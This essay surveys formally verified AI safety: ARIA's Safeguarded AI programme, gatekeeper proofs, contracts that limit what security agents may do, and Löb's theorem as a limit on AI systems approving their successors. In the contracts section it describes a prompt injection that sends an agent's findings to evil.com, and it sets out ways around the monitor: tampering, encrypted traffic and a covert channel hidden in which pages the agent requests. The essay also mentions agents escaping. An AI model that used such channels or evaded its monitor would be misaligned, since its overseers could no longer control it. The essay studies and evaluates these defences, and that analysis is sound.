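The largest attempt to build such gatekeepers is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Dalrymple directed it at first. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

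One part of the programme would create the mathematical tools, and another would adapt AI models to use them. A third would apply the result to energy networks, clinical trials and other areas. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 nine teams across the UK received funding for applications.

That November, ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for the machine-learning part of the plan shortly before applications closed, and put the money into tools instead. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

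ARIA later dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus. The programme had set out to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in frontier AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, whether or not the AI is behind a gatekeeper.

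ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects, including ones on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. A further call, worth £20 million according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, offers three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build verified components. A separate team will attack these components. HACMS, a DARPA programme, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a helicopter.

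In autumn 2026, ARIA's programme page listed no finished system with a safety guarantee. The team behind the project it described most fully, which concerns pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so this doesn't show that gatekeepers are infeasible. ARIA gave up the original plan before anyone had tested the complete design, because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of agreement.

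### Modelling and measuring the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs work for systems with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that people don't yet know what much of our DNA and RNA does.

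*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This is the weakest version of the objection, since new theories of quantum gravity, for example, are unlikely to change how a power station works. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside those limits.

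Dalrymple and colleagues answer the broader objection by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if accurate models of the world are possible.

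That last argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. An AI could know enough biology to make one dangerous virus even if no one, including the AI, knew enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Its knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.

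For DNA machines, the objection applies to some specifications but not others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes both kinds. One specification requires that a machine provably can't make certain known pathogens, which involves comparing sequences with a list. The list would miss a new pathogen, but it would stop people from ordering known ones. The other requires an AI to verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a bound, which would need the biology Hatfield-Dodds says we lack.

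Even with perfect rules, a proof needs sufficiently accurate data about the state of the world, which *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues would be very difficult to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone isn't enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells. They want to infer such facts from observations and allow conservatively for errors.

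This works best when errors stay small and measurements are frequent. The grid operator can read the meters again every few seconds, so a five-minute forecast has little time to go wrong. An error that doubles every day, with nobody able to correct it, is about a thousand times as large after ten days. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. That would suit a power station, but not a virus that has already left the laboratory, because it can't be recalled.

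### Defining harm

A general assistant should never give harmful advice, but nobody can specify this requirement exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. To verify this, people would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

Joseph Halpern, one of their co-authors, has worked with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler on a general definition of harm. In simplified form, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than some default level, and an alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

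Suppose a grid controller cuts off the northern half of a city for twenty minutes to prevent an hours-long blackout of the whole city. The people in the north aren't harmed if the alternative was to do nothing, because they would have lost power for longer, but they are harmed if the alternative was to cut off the southern half. The definition makes this disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the alternative and the default level. Ammann's plan mentions specifications that bound the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. That standard would allow the controller to cut off the north, even if it chose the north every time.

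Designers can specify something easier to measure than harm, such as the number of homes without power. But a controller could keep that number at zero by letting the voltage fall low enough to damage appliances. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues reduce the incentive to exploit the measure by allowing only specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A controller that has met its limit then gains nothing by optimizing further, although it may still meet the limit in a way nobody wanted.

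Proponents' best reply is that many useful specifications don't mention harm. People can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can define what it means for its camera software to recognise every object correctly. Proponents also rightly point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal account of what the system should aim for. But a company that trains a model on people's ratings doesn't claim to have proved anything, so a flawed account creates less false confidence.

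### Speed and competition

The grid controller has five minutes for each decision, and a car has a fraction of a second. Searching for a new proof each time would often take too long, but engineers can do most of the proving in advance. In the grid example, they could prove once that every proposal is acceptable if the lines never have to bring in more than 500 megawatts. The gatekeeper then only has to do one subtraction and one comparison for each proposal.

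For systems that change continuously, a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks as the system settles, serves a similar purpose. Suppose the grid's frequency differs from its target by x, and the controller reduces this difference to 0.8x at each step. Then x² falls to 0.64x², so a difference that starts within half a hertz stays within it. The proof needs only one inequality and covers every future step. For complicated systems with neural controllers, Ammann expects AI to find such functions by training and a small trusted program to check them.

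Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed practical limits that engineers have understood for decades. Advocates answer that the past is a poor guide, since AI makes both attacks and proofs much easier. The formal proofs of 2026 support the claim that AI reduces the labour of proving, but they don't show that a short proof exists for every system people would like to use.

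Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified tools, but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of general AI. He argues that a company offering only verified programs will lose to competitors that offer capable general models.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require AI companies to prove to a regulator that a new system meets safety standards before they may sell it, as drug companies must for new drugs. Chips would enforce the rule automatically. In his talk, Tegmark says that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers could reuse specifications and tools, so each new system would cost less to verify. They also argue that rival states could check each other's certificates without trusting each other, as they do with inspections under nuclear treaties.

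These arguments cover why a rule might work once it exists, but not how to get it adopted in time. ARIA's change of plan suggests that people who wanted such a rule had become less hopeful. How much wide adoption matters depends on the application. A global ban on unverified programs fails if one large country stays out, but a verified firewall helps protect the hospital that installs it even if no other hospital does the same.

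### Contracts for software agents

Software agents already send requests, change files and run programs, and their owners can control these actions without predicting all their consequences. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes formal rules for agents that look for security flaws. These agents need to be able to attack systems, but only those their client has authorized.

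In the main example, a client lets an agent test the subdomains of example.com. The agent may only read from the site, using HTTP GET and HEAD requests, and may send at most 10,000 of them. It must not touch local files or start programs, and it may report only to the client's dashboard. A monitor checks each attempted action against the contract and everything the agent has done so far.

| Attempted action | Decision | Reason |
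|---|---|---|
| GET a page on api.example.com | Allow | The target and the method are both permitted |
| GET a page there that redirects to admin.example-corp.com | Allow | The request itself goes to a permitted target |
| Follow the redirect | Block | The new target belongs to another domain |
| POST an attack to the login page | Block | Only GET and HEAD are permitted |
| Send data to evil.com | Block | Neither the target nor the recipient is permitted |

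The agent attempts the last action because a page on the site contains hidden instructions to send its findings to evil.com. The monitor doesn't need to detect the trick or know what the agent intended.

This is why the proof can cover every possible agent. Leaving out the request limit and other rules that depend on earlier actions, the core of it is a few lines of Lean:

```lean
theorem only_permitted {α : Type} (ok : α → Bool)
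    (wanted : List α) :
    ∀ e ∈ wanted.filter ok, ok e = true := by
  intro e h
  exact (List.mem_filter.mp h).2
```

Here `wanted` is the list of everything the agent tries to do, and `filter` keeps only the actions that pass the test `ok`. The theorem holds for any list, so it holds whether the agent is honest, confused or hostile. For the complete rules, the invariant is that the actions so far satisfy the contract. The invariant is true before the agent acts, and the monitor admits an action only if the invariant remains true afterwards. David and colleagues prove this, and Lean has checked the core theorems.

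They also state clearly which conditions Lean hasn't checked: every relevant action must pass through the monitor before it takes effect, the monitor must interpret the action correctly, and nobody may tamper with the monitor. These conditions can fail in ordinary ways. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a monitor deep in the operating system can see where a request goes but not whether it is a GET or a POST. To enforce the contract, the monitor has to read the request before encryption. And a contract that permitted downloads from a package registry might have let OpenAI's agents escape in July.

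The client's instructions also leave questions open. For example, one subdomain may lead to another company's servers, and whoever writes the contract has to decide whether the agent may test them. If that decision is wrong, a monitor that works correctly will still enforce it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover hidden messages. If the site has 1,024 pages and an attacker can read the server's log, the agent can use its choice of pages over 10,000 permitted requests to send 12,500 characters, enough for a long list of passwords. Lowering the contract's limit on requests reduces this, but then the agent can test less.

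Other projects give agents rules in a special-purpose language, or track where information comes from and where it may go. An email program with such tracking could prevent text from an unknown website from determining who receives a message. David and colleagues consider these methods useful but say the methods don't make the boundary between permitted and forbidden effects the main object of proof.

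These controls don't need a large world model because they restrict actions rather than consequences, but permitted actions can still cause harm. On some badly designed websites, opening a link deletes a record. An agent that opened every link on such a site would erase the client's data while sending only permitted GET requests and staying below its limit. To rule this out, the contract's author would need to know what each link does, which may be what the client hired the agent to find out.

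## Whether a system can prove its successor trustworthy

Suppose engineers let the controller of a power station install its own replacement. The old controller, A, takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action is safe. The new controller, B, is faster but follows the same rule with the same theory. Installing B is an action, so A can do it only if T proves that everything B will do is safe.

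A can't examine B's future actions one by one, because B is useful precisely when it finds actions that A wouldn't have found. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) requires an account of trust to work even when A can't predict what B will do. It calls this requirement the Vingean principle, a term from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) made the problem part of MIRI's research agenda under the name Vingean reflection.

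So A has to use B's rule to argue that whatever B does is safe because it has a safety proof in T. But T can't prove in general that an action with such a proof is safe, even though this sounds trivial.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for the claim that P has a proof in T. Then □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that, for any theory T with enough arithmetic and a list of axioms that a program can produce,

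if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it already proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and let T′ be T with the extra axiom "not P".

1. In T′, P is false, so □P must be false too. T′ therefore proves that T has no proof of P.
2. If T has no proof of P, then adding "not P" to T can't cause a contradiction. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
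3. By Gödel's theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T′ is inconsistent.
4. This means that "not P" contradicts T, and so T proves P.

### The obstacle

Now let Safe(a) be the claim that action a is safe.

1. B takes action a only if □Safe(a). A can prove this from B's code.
2. To conclude that B's actions are safe, A wants T to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a.
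3. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Safe(a) for every action a.
4. One possible action is to switch off the station and both transmission lines, and T proves that this is unsafe. So T contradicts itself.

If T is consistent, A therefore can't use it to give B general approval. By the same argument, A can't approve an exact copy of itself, even though it regularly relies on its own proofs.

A can approve B if B uses a weaker theory than A does. Suppose A's theory is T plus the axiom that T is consistent, while B uses T alone. Kang and Kim showed that a consistent theory never proves an unsafe program safe, so A can prove that whatever B proves safe is safe, provided Safe(a) is a safety property in their sense. But B lacks the extra axiom, so B's own successor has to use a theory weaker than T.

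Let T₀ be some basic theory, T₁ be T₀ plus "T₀ is consistent", T₂ be T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on. A controller that starts with T₁₀₀ can hand over to one with T₉₉, and after a hundred handovers the theory is T₀. The lost axioms hardly matter for running a power station, because proofs about loads and transmission lines don't use them. Engineers who expect ten replacements could start with T₁₀ or higher. But they would have to choose the number in advance, and a system that keeps redesigning itself could exceed any number they chose.

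### Finished proofs and future proofs

None of this prevents A from using a proof that B has already found. Suppose B sends A a million-line proof that 220 megawatts is a safe setting. A runs its checker, and if the proof passes, A has its own proof in T that the setting is safe. A never needs the claim that everything T proves is true. People are in the same position when they check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

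The situation is different if B will control a spacecraft near Jupiter. A radio signal takes more than half an hour each way, and B may have to act within seconds. A has to approve B before launch, when the proofs on which B will act don't exist yet, so in this case A does need a general licence.

Limiting the length of B's proofs helps in principle. If B considers only proofs of up to 1,000 bits, T can check every candidate proof for each action. If one proves the action safe, T proves it too, and if none does, B won't take the action. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, too many to try, and checking them all would mean doing all of B's reasoning in advance.

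A can also avoid the problem by proving B safe without relying on B's reasoning. The theorem by David and colleagues about monitored agents holds for any list of attempted actions, so if all of B's commands pass through a gatekeeper that blocks every dangerous setting, A can prove that installing B is safe even if B's theory is inconsistent. But if B can replace the gatekeeper, A again needs to know what B would accept as a replacement.

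People who supervise the process can also accept from outside that T is consistent. Anyone who relies on Lean already accepts something similar about Lean's logic. The obstacle applies to a machine that must approve its successors without such help.

### Tiling agents

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A tiling agent approves building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They could extend their results to probabilities only crudely, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

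A later forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, proposes a rule for a game in which a program X makes one move and then hands over to a successor Y. X accepts Y only if Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. If Y is X itself, this is trivially provable, so X accepts itself with no loss of strength.

The post also shows that X never loses. X is built so that it can't lose in one step. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, the Y that X accepts can't lose in one step either. X makes one safe move before handing over to Y, so X can't lose in two steps, which means that Y can't either, and so on for any number of steps.

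The rule works because X compares Y with X's own program instead of requiring a proof that Y is safe outright. Löb's theorem still applies, since the argument that X never loses assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound, and Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself. People can make that assumption when they build X. The rule's practical weakness is that X needs either a complete safety proof for Y or a proof comparing the two programs, and the comparison could be very hard if Y has a radically new design.

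### Reflection inside HOL

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, the co-author of Candle who later published the false Collatz disproof, worked on the problem in the proof assistant HOL4. Their paper *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* describes a tool that produces theorems of the form "if φ is provable, then φ".

The tool has to assume that there is a very large infinite set, called a large cardinal, because HOL's own axioms don't provide one. With this assumption, HOL4 can construct a mathematical model of its own logic and prove that every theorem of HOL is true in the model. The tool also has to prove that φ means the same inside the model as outside it. Otherwise, the theorem would show only that some statement about the model is true.

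This works out in full detail the step from a stronger theory to a weaker one. A system that uses HOL plus the assumption can approve one that uses HOL alone. To verify systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. They also implemented a technique called model polymorphism, which lets one proof work at any level of the hierarchy.

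They showed that a proof assistant can handle this kind of reasoning, which had previously existed mostly on paper. But the tool depends on assumptions outside HOL, and it applies only to systems whose safety can be stated exactly in HOL. It doesn't help with the uncertain world models that a controller for a hospital or a city would need.

### Interactive proofs

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes a way for a weaker system to check a stronger one. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited abilities questions a more powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier chooses its questions at random, so it is very likely to catch a lie.

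Carlson illustrates this with a verifier who can't tell red from green. The prover claims that two wallets, which look the same to her, have different colours. She puts them behind her back, switches them or leaves them as they were, and asks him which is which. If he can't see a difference either, he has a 50% chance of guessing correctly each time, and a chance of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, she therefore has good reason to believe that the colours differ.

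Interactive proofs can also establish claims for which nobody knows a short certificate, such as the number of ways to make a large logical formula true. The verifier asks about simpler and simpler versions of the formula, making random choices at each step, until she can do the count herself. A prover who lied about the original number almost certainly has to keep lying to stay consistent, and the verifier catches the last lie by comparing it with her own count.

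Carlson wants people to question the first generally intelligent AI in this way, and each generation of AI to question the next. The bound on the error holds no matter how powerful the prover is, as long as the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because the verifier checks one particular claim, as it would when checking a finished proof.

One of Carlson's applications is to detect whether someone has altered an AI's control program. Suppose the original program always refuses a certain request, and the altered one grants it if thirty yes-or-no conditions all hold. A random test with yes or no for each condition finds the difference with a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, less than one in a billion. But the verifier can write both programs as polynomials, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They then differ by

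x₁ · x₂ · … · x₃₀.

If she substitutes random whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps only the remainder after division by 97, the product is nonzero with probability (96/97)³⁰, or about 73%. Ten tests would all miss the alteration about twice in a million attempts.

The test works only on programs that are simple flow charts in which no path checks the same condition twice, and a neural network isn't one. It also shows only that a program matches a reference copy, which may itself be unsafe.

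Carlson's more ambitious plan is to represent each rule and test in an AI's control system by a prime number, so that a behaviour is a product of primes. In one example, 31 stands for the test "Is task ethical?", and the path to this test has the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Divisibility by 31 shows that the path includes the ethics test, but not that the test gives the right answer. Carlson concedes that people currently can't, in general, state ethical axioms precisely, and describes the methods as necessary but not sufficient.

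Some of the proposed checks only sample behaviours at random. If one behaviour in a billion is unsafe, a million random samples have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The wallet test and the polynomial test are much stronger because a false claim has a large chance of failing in every round. Nobody has found a way to express "this AI is safe" as a claim that can be tested like this.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

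Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), prove that an AI system can have at most two of three properties. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume it is accurate, for whatever reason.
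- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system A that is asked whether programs always halt. They construct a program G that takes two inputs, another program P and a record of A's work. G checks whether the record shows a genuine run of A that ends with the verdict "P always halts". If it doesn't, G stops. Otherwise, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different answer from P's.

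If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only after A has correctly certified that P halts. But an accurate A can't certify that G always halts. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that certification. G would then have to run itself on the same input and return an answer different from its own. No program that halts can do this, so the certification would be wrong. People who trust A can still prove in a few lines that G always halts.

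People have an advantage over A because their proof uses the premise that A is accurate, which A can't use to reach the same verdict. A second AI that trusts A could use this premise and solve the problem just as easily. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that an improved system, A′, might solve the problem built from A but would face a new one built from A′. This resembles the ladder of theories above, where T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, but proving that T₁ is consistent takes T₂.

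Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that each accurate, trusted system fails on some problem that people can solve. They distinguish this from the older argument of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds can do what no machine can. Critics of that older argument reply that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

"Human-level" therefore has an unusual meaning in their theorem. An AI that settled every famous conjecture but answered "don't know" for G would not count as human-level. The theorem also has a version with a time limit of n steps. In that version, people who trust the system have a short proof that a certain program doesn't finish within the limit, but the system needs nearly n steps to answer. If n is 10¹⁸, that takes about 32 years at a billion steps a second.

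Another version of the limit concerns programs that may enter states defined beforehand as harmful, and it applies to checking systems that always halt and don't enter such states themselves. The limit makes a gatekeeper less useful but not less safe, since it can refuse to run a program when its answer is "don't know".

### Evidence instead of proof

Many people think such obstacles matter little in practice. Engineers replace software after testing it, and people hand work to colleagues without proving that those colleagues reason soundly. Today's frontier models are neural networks, and none of them needs a formal proof before it acts. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that reasons with probabilities might be able to trust its successor.

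Armstrong didn't prove that such an agent would do so. Demski and colleagues have since sketched some results using a different idea of trust, in which an agent trusts a later agent if it doesn't prefer to modify that agent. In a logical system, according to *Tiling Agents*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, trust comes from a proof that the conclusions of later agents will be true. Demski and colleagues' definition also covers people, since an AI that trusted people in this sense wouldn't interfere when they decided to change it or switch it off.

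Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once to maximise its expected reward. If the reward depends only on what the agent does, it gains nothing by modifying itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so no agent has to trust another.

An agent that makes each decision separately can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It may therefore settle for red both times, and would have an incentive to modify itself into an agent that coordinates better.

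Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and prove that the agent then has no reason to modify itself. Their most realistic theorem also limits each modification to a single future choice. It requires the agent to estimate the value of its best future action as well as if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

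Agents also need a way to be uncertain about mathematics. In ordinary probability theory, anyone who believes some axioms must be certain of all their consequences, which no real system can work out. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead requires only beliefs that a bookmaker with limited computing power can't easily exploit by offering bets. These beliefs improve as the system computes for longer. Demski and colleagues report that the theory can handle some of the reasoning about oneself that their theorems require.

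Logical induction hasn't yet produced a satisfactory theorem about trust in successors. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an agent that has to judge its later choices by those beliefs. The inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any time, and a full description of its own beliefs is far longer than any of those statements. Demski and colleagues suggest repairs but expect the improved results to be "still woefully unrealistic".

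Using probabilities doesn't remove every limit of this kind. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that always halts and either gives the probability that a program halts, to within 0.25, or answers "don't know". For each such system, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but about which the system always answers "don't know".

The main reply to the practical view is that small risks accumulate over many redesigns. To keep the total risk of a billion redesigns below 1%, each could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 100 billion, and no realistic amount of testing can show that a redesign is that safe. A formal proof might, if its assumptions were equally reliable.

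That reply is convincing for a system that redesigns itself many times with nobody able to intervene. It is much weaker if people test each new version, keep the old one and can switch back, because a flaw then needn't pass to the next version. In that case, they can rely on evidence for each replacement and use proofs for the parts they can specify, such as the gatekeeper.
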